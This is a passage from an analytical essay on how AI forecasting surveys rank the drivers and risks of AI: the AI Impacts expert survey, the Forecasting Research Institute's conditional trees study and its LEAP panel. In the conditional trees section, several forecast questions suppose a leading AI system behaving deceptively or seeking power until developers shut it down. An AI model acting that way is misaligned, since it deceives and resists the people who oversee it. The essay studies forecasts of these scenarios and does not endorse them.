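With λ = 0.5 (strongly diminishing returns), algorithmic progress falls by about 29%. Since algorithms account for 40% of the total, overall progress falls by 12%. The same expert therefore gives 20% for algorithms and 12% for researcher effort, despite believing that researchers produced every algorithmic advance. The answer for researcher effort is lower because of diminishing returns, so it doesn't show that researchers matter less than the algorithms they invent.

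Funding pays for researchers, so halving it should slow progress at least as much as halving their effort alone, and the survey's ranking is consistent with this. The estimates also depend heavily on whether experts assume that the other inputs stay fixed. If computing had remained expensive, researchers might have worked harder on efficient algorithms, and an expert who allows for this will estimate a smaller loss of progress than one who doesn't.

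All five estimates concern the past decade. An input that explains much of the progress up to 2023 may be close to a limit, and the list does not include AI that does AI research. The ranking is therefore indirect evidence about what will determine when advanced AI arrives.

### Tasks and occupations

The survey's forecasts of that date better show how much the method affects the results, because the organisers deliberately varied the questions. They asked some randomly chosen respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

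The forecasts for when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every occupation are decades apart. Yet occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
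| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some of these dates differ by a year or two between publications because the organisers changed their code and data cleaning. Only some of the participants in a round answered each question. In 2023, 1,714 answers were about tasks and 774 were about occupations. Questions were assigned at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are very unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years.

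Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. Only the task question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Only the occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which occupation would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when they thought of occupations, or estimated when employers would actually adopt the machines, despite being told not to. Sarma and colleagues make this last mistake too when they describe the occupation estimate, in their review of forecasting methods, as one that requires economic deployment.

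The organisers also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers with equal weight.

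For a third estimate, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then assumed the same pace would continue. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks but far below the 93 years for occupations.

### Averaging probabilities or taking the median

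Grace and colleagues calculated the dates 2047 and 2116 by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaging the curves' probabilities for every year, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. The results are therefore not the dates given by a median expert, although people often call them medians. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to find out how much the results depend on such choices.

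Averaging years would not work, because the organisers coded "never" as 100 million years. Among respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the mean answer was about 784,000 years from now and the median was 70. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred is enough to produce that mean. If probabilities are averaged instead, a "never" counts as 0% in any given year.

The main alternative is to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the mean chance of full automation within 20 years was 12.3% and the median was 2%. Within 50 years, the mean was 24.7% and the median was 10%. In the near term, a minority who give high probabilities raise the mean. In the far future, most respondents are close to certain, and a minority who doubt it lower the mean. The median therefore gives a later date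 for a small chance of advanced AI and an earlier date for a large chance.

The earlier 2016 round fits this pattern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation and 100 years for a 50% chance, or 2066 and 2116. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2036, 30 years earlier, but reaches 50% in 2138, 22 years later. The comparison is rough because the averaged curve also uses answers from people who gave probabilities for fixed dates.

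Adamczewski's own headline date for the 2023 survey is 2073. The table below compares his analysis with his reconstruction of the earlier method, which reaches a 50% chance for occupations in 2110, slightly before the published 2116.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
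| Tasks and occupations merged, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 because Adamczewski merges the answers about tasks with those about occupations and gives both equal weight, not because he uses the median. He notes that his method gives very similar 50% dates when he analyses the two questions separately. The choice of median matters much more at the ends of the range.

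His reason for merging is that readers will remember one date whatever AI Impacts publishes. Of the twenty articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and thirteen gave neither. AI Impacts had already admitted the problem in its 2022 announcement, reposted by Stein-Perlman (2022) in *2022 AI expert survey results*, where it described the headline date as "biasedly" leaving out the occupation question.

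Still, a merged date is not an answer to either question, and it hides the largest disagreement in the data. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. For some years, neither the median nor the mean describes the respondents well. Their probabilities for full automation by 2080 or 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and the mean falls between them.

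The choice of curve made little difference to the combined forecast. The curve that Grace and colleagues used often cannot pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and it sometimes misses one badly, but Adamczewski got almost the same forecast with curves that fit exactly.

### The reply to critics

Critics of the survey have mostly worried about who answered. Some think the response rate is low, or that respondents skipped the difficult questions. Others suspect that people alarmed by AI were more likely to take part. Grace replies that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations can expect a response rate of about 10%, and that a recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. Some questions have few answers because they were randomly assigned to only some of the respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who began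 the survey finished it.

Her most convincing answer is to the objection that alarmed people were more likely to take the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as respondents overall. People who had given the subject so little thought are unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

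The sample underrepresents industry researchers, who were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations, who were 69% as likely. Grace and colleagues tested whether such traits were related to views on the date and consequences of advanced AI, and found mostly small effects. Those tests did not cover views on inputs, on which industry researchers could well differ from academics.

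Grace is more cautious about wording. The organisers ask test respondents to think aloud as they answer, give different people different versions of some questions, and report how the answers differ. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Her defence of the survey is fair, but in making it she concedes that the results depend on how the questions are worded.

A large sample cannot remove that dependence. It makes the average answer to a given question precise, so the 95% bootstrap interval around the combined forecast is narrow. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart. In his merged analysis, the middle half of respondents give probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Surveying ten times as many people would narrow the bootstrap interval, but it would leave the spread of individual forecasts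 and the 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts about the same.

A large sample would let the organisers test whether the wording of the question affects the ranking. The preprint describes no alternative wordings for the inputs. The organisers could ask half of the respondents to imagine computing costs falling half as far on a log scale, and the other half to imagine every project having half as much computing. If computing dropped from first place under the second wording, that would suggest it led in 2023 because the first wording describes a larger cut.

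## The conditional trees study: a ranking from 8 superforecasters and 11 experts

AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers for quick estimates, while the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more useful, asked a few people to spend longer on theirs. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how FRI ranked possible future events by how much each would change someone's estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The study defined this as a fall in the population to below 5,000 people with AI as a proximate cause.

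A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might precede an outcome. Each event has a factor showing how much more or less likely the outcome is if the event happens. The factor need not reflect cause and effect, so the ranked items are cruxes, meaning events that would change the forecast whether or not they affect the outcome.

### From 24 interviews to 13 questions

The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, for about an hour each. They found the experts through their funders and their own contacts. They wanted a mix of views but mostly reached people who were worried about AI. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had put it at 3%. The researchers included the three superforecasters partly to represent lower estimates.

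Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then named events, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly raise that probability. Anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions would receive $1,000. The interviewers noticed that people tended to choose dramatic, improbable events over more likely, less dramatic ones, and they suspect that their interviewing technique encouraged this.

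FRI staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions, most with exact conditions, sometimes changing their content. One interviewee described a "warning shot", an early and visible failure, in which AI locks many people out of some important part of administrative life and the response is inadequate. The final version omits the condition about an inadequate response. It counts the event if AI systems in some country do any one of five things by 2030, such as freezing assets belonging to 1% of the population for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

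Rating 75 questions at twenty minutes each would have taken every respondent 25 hours, so FRI filtered the questions first. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question. Five colleagues and collaborators who knew the worried experts well stood in for them and tried to predict which questions the experts would find informative.

The filter was not a simple cutoff, because the researchers wanted variety. The thirteen questions that went forward comprised:

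- two that led the superforecasters' list and four that the stand-ins ranked highest;
- two with the highest value of discrimination, meaning that their answers should do most to change the disagreement between the camps;
- one that both camps seemed to find informative;
- two controls, which the researchers drew at random from questions in the bottom half for both camps;
- two popular questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

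The main survey ran in July 2023. For each question, respondents gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. The eight superforecasters received all thirteen questions, and seven or eight of them answered each one. The eleven experts had less time, so each chose a survey of either three or six questions drawn at random from the thirteen. Each question therefore has only four to six expert answers, for a total of 63 out of a possible 143. In a later survey, the superforecasters rated two interview questions that the filter had dropped and eight more from forecasting platforms.

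The experts put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Nearly all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study cannot show whether a difference between the two rankings comes from expertise, forecasting skill or level of worry.

### Three orders from the same answers

McCaslin and colleagues started with value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects a question's answer to change their forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will not cause extinction has little left to learn, so even an excellent question has a low VOI for them. The main ranking therefore uses percent of maximum (POM), which is the VOI as a share of what the person would gain from a question that settled whether AI will cause extinction. A POM of 5% means the person expects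 the answer to remove a twentieth of their uncertainty. The researchers averaged each question's POM across respondents.

The researchers also calculated two alternatives as checks. One, the standardised POM, takes each respondent's POM for a question, subtracts their average over all the questions they answered, and divides by the standard deviation of their answers. The researchers then averaged these scores. Standardising corrects for people who give high or widely spread values to everything, which matters most for the experts because each rated a different handful of questions.

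The other check, pairwise wins, also resamples the respondents to create simulated panels, much like the bootstrap. It then compares the questions in pairs across those panels and gives the percentage of comparisons each question wins.

The table shows the superforecasters' results for the 2030 questions. Its last column gives relative risk, which is the probability of extinction if the event happens divided by the present probability, averaged over respondents.

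| Event by 2030 | Mean POM | Standardised POM | Pairwise wins | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deprives many people of rights or assets | 3.55% | 0.13 | 83% | 13.4 |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 1.68% | −0.04 | 59% | 2.5 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 1.37% | 0.57 | 75% | 1.9 |
| A leading AI system behaves deceptively | 0.98% | 0.23 | 64% | 3.2 |
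| AI enters nuclear weapons control, or experts fear it | 0.68% | −0.07 | 50% | 1.5 |
| A computer wins a well-known bet on the Turing test | 0.27% | 0.00 | 33% | 1.1 |
| An AI arms race has no clear winner | 0.26% | −0.28 | 33% | 1.0 |
| AI buys goods and services autonomously | 0.02% | −0.55 | 3% | 1.0 |

The question about rights and assets ranks first by mean POM and by pairwise wins, but third by standardised POM, where the pathogen question ranks first. The question about deep-learning revenue drops from second to fifth. The bottom two places hardly change.

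The rankings for 2050 to 2070 also differ by measure. Among the superforecasters, the question with the highest mean POM, 6.34%, asks about AI killing more than a million people by 2050, without anyone intending it, followed by an ineffectual global response. That question has 67% of pairwise wins, compared with 87% for one about developers shutting down an expensive AI system because it sought power. A third question, which combines heavy spending on AI with little progress or political interest in safety, ranks first by standardised POM even though its mean POM is only 0.54%.

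The question about rights and assets ranked first on the experts' 2030 list by all three measures. Autonomous purchasing came second by mean POM and pairwise wins but fourth by standardised POM. Among the experts' later questions, the one about the absence of any aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most subjects) had the highest mean POM, 14.71%, and won 95% of its comparisons. The power-seeking question ranked narrowly above it by standardised POM.

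We can't tell from the data which of these orders is right. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference in mean POM between any two questions of the same period in either group. The difference closest to significance was among the experts, between 14.71% for the absence of aligned AGI and 0.25% for a question about failing institutions (p = 0.638).

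One weakness of standardising is that a question's score depends on which other questions are on the list. In the superforecasters' results, power-seeking beat high spending with little safety by 0.75 to 0.62 on the original thirteen questions. When the two restored interview questions were added, high spending led by 0.67 to 0.53, even though nobody had changed an answer about power-seeking or high spending. The order reversed because the added questions shifted each respondent's average and standard deviation. The Borda count depends on the rest of the list in a similar way, but a question's mean POM does not.

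This reversal affected which questions the researchers chose for a follow-up on combinations of events. They planned to take the question with the highest mean POM and the one with the highest standardised POM from each period. In the later period, high spending with little safety had the highest standardised POM, but they chose power-seeking instead because its mean POM and pairwise wins were higher and its standardised POM was close. The choice looks sensible, but they made it after seeing the scores.

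Seven superforecasters then gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of the four chosen events. Their average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and 0.3 times that level if none did. Their average starting estimate had by then risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. Two people had revised their forecasts, one of them from 1% to 4.2%, and that person's forecast accounts for 0.6 of the 0.94 percentage points.

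### How one answer decided first place

The question about rights and assets ranks first among the superforecasters' 2030 questions because of one respondent, for whom it had a POM of 25%. That answer contributes about 3.1 percentage points to the eight superforecasters' average of 3.55%. The other seven average roughly 0.5%, which would put the question fifth of eight if the other questions' averages stayed the same.

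The extreme answer looks deliberate. The forecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and the probability of the event at 0.5%, and said that if the event happened, the probability of extinction would rise a hundredfold, to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so that one scenario accounts for half of this forecaster's total risk. Someone who believes this should find the question very informative. The other seven thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, and on average would not have changed their estimate of the risk if it happened.

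McCaslin and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean knowing that one answer could dominate it. They argue that in a very small group, an apparent outlier may represent a real faction in the larger population. If an eighth of all superforecasters saw this scenario as the main route to extinction, a report that used the median would hide a view worth knowing about. They are right that a median can hide a sizeable minority, as it did with compute in the invented panel of nine, but a single person cannot show that a faction exists. Using the mean keeps a possible faction visible, but it also means that one different recruit could have changed what ranked first.

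The filter had instead ranked questions by the median VOI in the superforecasters' snap answers. That is probably why it dropped the question about a million deaths, whose high score also came from a single forecaster. This question had a mean POM of 6.82% in the snap answers, the highest for its period. It returned only in the later survey, where it ranked first overall for superforecasters.

Resampling reduces an outlier's influence but doesn't remove it. If the simulations redraw the whole panel with replacement, any one of seven forecasters will be missing from about a third of the redrawn panels. The question about a million deaths won 67% of its comparisons, which is roughly what we would expect if it nearly always won when its strongest supporter was on the panel and nearly always lost otherwise.

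### The same forecasters two months earlier

The superforecasters had already rated most of the questions two months earlier, in the one-minute round. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's earlier and later POM values was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.31), so knowing which questions someone found informative in the first round was almost no help in predicting which they would find informative in the second.

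The question about deep-learning revenue had a POM of zero for every respondent in the first round but came second in the main survey. The answers of the forecaster who gave the 25% answer changed even more. In the first round, this person's POM was 1.8% for the question about rights and assets and 43% for the pathogen question. In the main survey, their POM for the pathogen question fell to 1.2%. That question's wording was incomplete in the first round, which may explain part of the fall, but the wording of the question about rights and assets did not change.

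Twenty minutes of thought should produce better answers than one minute, so some change is welcome, and the low correlation is not purely a measure of unreliability. But it weakens the argument that the 25% answer represents a faction's view, because two months earlier this person's strong opinion was about a different scenario.

The later questions gave a correlation of 0.99 between the two rounds, but most of it probably comes from the question about a million deaths. That question averaged 6.82% in the first round and 6.34% in the second, both times because of an outlier from the same person, and one extreme value that recurs in both rounds can produce a very high correlation by itself. The power-seeking question also kept a similar average, at 1.71% and then 1.59%, although several forecasters had moved in opposite directions. For the questions that scored below 1%, the correlations were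 only 0.1 to 0.4.

### Ordering by relative risk

Relative risk, which seems the more natural measure of how alarming an event would be, gives a different order from mean POM. In the superforecasters' 2030 table, deceptive behaviour is fourth by mean POM but second by relative risk, while the pathogen question moves from third to fourth. Among the experts' later questions, high spending with little safety has by far the highest relative risk, at 4.2, compared with 1.5 for the absence of aligned AGI, but its mean POM is lower, at 10.19% compared with 14.71%.

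The main reason is that relative risk doesn't account for how likely the event is. The experts gave high spending with little safety a 19% chance and the absence of aligned AGI a 46% chance. A forecaster learns something from an event with close to even odds whether or not it happens. The imaginary forecaster in the first section ranked a stall in compute above a war for the same reason.

POM also differs from relative risk in counting an update equally whether it raises or lowers the risk. For the superforecasters, the absence of aligned AGI by 2070 has a relative risk of 0.8, the lowest of the seven later questions, yet it comes fourth by mean POM. The question's conditions cover both a world without AGI and one where AGI exists but nobody has managed to align it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters read it as a reassuring sign that no AGI of any kind would exist.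 The experts' estimates of extinction rose, presumably because they imagined unaligned AGI.

Relative risk is hard to compare between the groups because its maximum depends on the starting probability. An expert who starts at 17% can multiply the risk by at most about six before reaching certainty, while a superforecaster who starts at 0.1% could multiply it by a thousand. Relative risk is also as sensitive to outliers as mean POM. The average of 13.4 for rights and assets comes from one answer of 100 and seven that average about 1.

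A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why a warning shot would make the experts more worried, when it might push governments to act. FRI replied that few people had answered and suggested that this kind of harm might not provoke a useful response. It added that in a parallel project the worried participants, many of them the same people, would have become less worried after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. The general category "warning shots" could therefore rank high on informativeness in both projects, even though the events would raise worry in one and lower it in the other.

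### Where the two groups agreed

Thirteen questions have ratings from both groups.

| Event | Date | Superforecasters' mean POM | Experts' mean POM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deprives many people of rights or assets | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Deceptive behaviour | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
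| Turing test bet | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Arms race with no clear winner | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| Autonomous purchasing | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Shutdown of a power-seeking system | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI executives, or very high research productivity | 2050 | 0.26% | 1.12% |
| Failing institutions | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| High spending with little safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
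| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Both groups ranked the question about rights and assets first of the seven for 2030, the most notable agreement in the study. An outlier raised its score among the experts too, because one of them gave the event only a 5% chance but would have tripled their estimate of the risk if it happened. The other experts also rated the question fairly highly, so its rank in that group rests on more than one opinion. The experts found four of the later questions more informative, though.

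Agreement on the rest of the 2030 list is weak. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two orders are unrelated, uses the difference d between a question's two ranks. Over the seven questions the squared differences add up to 44, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 44) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.21.

Autonomous purchasing accounts for 25 of the 44, since it ranks last for the superforecasters and second for the experts. Without it, the correlation would be 0.6. Across all thirteen questions, the correlation is about 0.05. With so few items, one question can change whether the groups seem to agree moderately or hardly at all.

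Autonomous purchasing ranked high among the experts, even though it was one of two random controls that the researchers expected to do badly. The other control, on failing institutions, did come last among the experts' later questions. Two controls are weak evidence about the filter, but the stand-ins' record was also mixed. For 2030, their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' mean POM, and the two questions they rated highest, deep-learning revenue and the arms race, came fourth and fifth of seven. They did moderately well on the later questions, where the correlation was positive, at about 0.4.

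So people who had worked closely with the worried experts could not predict which near-term events those experts would find informative. The filter may therefore have discarded better questions than it kept. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the discarded 2030 questions might have been better than the average one in the survey. The experts rated only eleven of the 75 interview questions.

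Three of the thirteen questions ranked in the top six by mean POM in both groups: rights and assets, power-seeking, and high spending with little safety. Power-seeking perhaps has the broadest support, because it also ranked first for the superforecasters and second for the experts by standardised POM, calculated over the thirteen questions. It did less well in the experts' pairwise comparisons, winning 47% of them.

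The groups held nearly opposite views of the questions about pathogens, autonomous purchasing, human–machine parity and the absence of aligned AGI. McCaslin and colleagues see a tentative pattern in which both groups value questions about concrete harm and only the experts value questions about alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split between worried and sceptical participants. The eight superforecasters took part in both projects and the worried groups overlapped, so this is not independent confirmation.

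The experts also found distant events far more informative than near ones. The later questions they rated, including human–machine parity, had an average POM of 5.9%, against 0.63% for those dated 2030. This difference was significant (p = .043) and held when any one question or respondent was removed. The superforecasters' averages, which cover only the interview questions, were close, at 1.5% and 1.2%. For the experts, then, every question in the 2030 ranking had a small POM, and learning the answer to even the top one would remove only slightly more than 1% of their uncertainty.

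### Comparison with popular questions

The study was meant to test a way of finding good questions, and it provides better evidence on this. The superforecasters rated thirteen interview questions and ten popular ones from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold Markets. The researchers had picked the popular questions mainly by how many people had forecast on them. Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones.

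For events due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but not significantly so (p = .10). Removing the single 25% answer would reduce the 2030 figure to roughly six, and removing the question about a million deaths would reduce the later figure to between four and five. Averages over whole sets of questions thus change much less when an outlier is removed than the rank of any one question does.

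The interview questions had two advantages. First, they came from a deliberate search for informative questions, which McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge should be expected to do better than choosing questions by popularity. People visit forecasting sites to predict things that interest them, such as whether AI will generate a full-length film or a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, and the superforecasters gave both of those questions a POM of 0.00%. Second, most of the interview questions had passed a filter in which the same superforecasters took part, though their answers on the 2030 questions were unstable, which suggests that the filter gave those questions only a small advantage.

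The comparison also reflects only the sceptics' judgment, because the experts rated just two popular questions. They ranked the Turing test bet last for 2030, but human–machine parity third of the six later questions, ahead of power-seeking. A fuller survey of worried experts might have found a smaller gap.

McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and warn readers not to put undue weight on them. They expect the results would differ significantly with more participants. To collect more forecasts, FRI opened the extinction question, four of the leading indicators and four conditional pairs to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Few people have responded. Metaculus' version of the question about rights and assets, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, had 16 forecasters at one count, with a group estimate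 of 7.9%. In the original study, superforecasters averaged 16% and experts 37%.

More forecasts would make the averages more stable, but they would still record only what people expect to learn. McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to the participants once the 2030 questions are resolved to see whether their estimates of extinction risk change as they predicted.

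## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: drivers named in written reasons

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks hundreds of people for forecasts and has them explain each one in their own words. FRI then looks for common themes in the explanations. In the conditional trees study, FRI asked a few people to attach probabilities to each crux, but LEAP panelists do not score the factors they mention, so any ranking of drivers would have to come from the text.

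*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, or waves, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts who completed at least one of these waves comprise 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. A new wave of five or six questions goes out roughly every month. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave, and experts earn $2,000 for a full year.

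The first wave overrepresented experts with ties to effective altruism (28% of respondents, compared with 14% of invitees) and underrepresented those working at leading AI labs (8%, compared with 18%). Murphy and colleagues count anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having ties to effective altruism. Weighting the forecasts to correct for these imbalances hardly changed the results. Analysts cannot weight the themes in the written reasons the same way unless they first count how many respondents in each group mentioned each theme.

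Panelists wrote 1.7 million words of reasons for their forecasts in the first three waves, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Human and AI judges score the reasons, and FRI gives prizes for the best. FRI keeps the scoring criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their reasons to them. The prizes reward careful explanations, but they may also encourage panelists to add considerations that had no effect on their forecasts.

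### Reasons for early and late dates

In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, FRI asked panelists about the arrival of AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

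The same wave asked which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040, which is almost exactly the question needed to rank drivers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the dates but not the factors, and refers readers to the LEAP website for an analysis of the reasons.

Murphy and colleagues quote some reasons from the earlier waves. One expert who expected a large impact pointed to investment and competition for talent. Another was torn between two ideas, that developers will run out of decent training data and that people wrongly think of intelligence as uniquely human. Two more drew opposite conclusions from recent progress. One saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five. The other thought the last three years of progress had been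 immense and could lead to highly autonomous systems. In a tally of drivers, both would count as mentions of recent progress, although the first was a reason for a late date and the second for an early one.

In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and they similarly cited restraint by developers for both early and late dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. They also pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

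People can also agree on a forecast for different reasons. In Wave 4 (late 2025), the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by 2030, and superforecasters expected nearly as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes deep disagreement in the reasoning behind such forecasts. Some forecasters attributed the building boom and high company valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff.

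FRI's summaries of these three waves do not give the number of forecasters who named each factor, so they cannot be used to rank timeline drivers. They do give a rough ranking of the routes to harm. Wave 9 asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which the median expert thought 62% likely by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. The ranking reflects how often forecasters expected each route, not how much damage they expected from it.

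### What a count of mentions would measure

Published counts would still not show how large an effect each factor has. For example, 60 of 100 forecasters might mention investment and think it brings AGI forward by one year, while another 15 mention a shortage of training data and think it delays AGI by ten. Investment would have four times as many mentions. But even if everyone who leaves a factor out thinks it has no effect, the average effect would be 0.6 years for investment and 1.5 years for the data shortage.

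How often panelists mention a driver also depends on what comes to mind. LEAP gives them background information and past figures for each question, which can influence what they write about. A panelist who sees a chart of rising investment, for example, is more likely to mention investment. Explanations also tend to focus on why a forecast is higher or lower than others, so a driver that all the experts consider essential could receive very few mentions.

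In the first three waves, 23% of superforecasters' explanations were over 200 words, compared with 8% of experts'. Longer explanations have room for more factors, so a simple count of factors could unintentionally give more weight to superforecasters' concerns.

FRI has used a better procedure for a related question. Panelists first described AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. FRI then listed the most common answers and asked what percentage of expert panelists will agree, by the end of 2030, that each one is a serious limitation. Every panelist considers every item, and the answers can be used to rank the items. The procedure could be applied to drivers too, although it would leave out any driver that few people mentioned in the first round.

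### The same harms under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 measured the effect of one driver, the speed of AI progress, much more directly. Panelists forecast the same harms under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's forecasts. A catastrophe means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

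| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk of catastrophe by five for both 2050 and 2100, but raises forecast cybercrime losses in 2031 by only about half. It seems to make almost no difference to life satisfaction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median forecast of life satisfaction in 2040 was about 5.5 to 5.6 across most groups and scenarios. How much rapid progress matters therefore depends heavily on the outcome, and counting mentions across a whole survey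 would hide this.

The result also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. Under rapid progress, the risk of catastrophe by 2030 rises more than twelvefold, the largest ratio in the table, but by less than one percentage point. The risk by 2100 rises only fivefold, but by eight percentage points.

The written reasons are more useful here because they help explain a number. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society and policymakers less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether early disasters would lead to protective measures before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of the population.

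These forecasts still do not estimate what would happen if somebody deliberately slowed AI down. A panelist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition or weaker regulation, and forecast a higher risk for those reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) claims only that the scenarios partially identify the additional risk. The scenarios also cannot rank drivers, because they vary only the speed of progress. To compare speed with regulation, for example, panelists would have to forecast the same harms under strict and lax rules.

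### Criticism of the fixed scenarios

The first wave had already included a question about three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the lack of a "none of these" option. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic considers this close to AGI and would have preferred a lowest scenario in which progress more or less stops. Presenting so much progress as the minimum might lead respondents to expect more of it. Forecasters on Metaculus, whom the critic considers optimistic about AI, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

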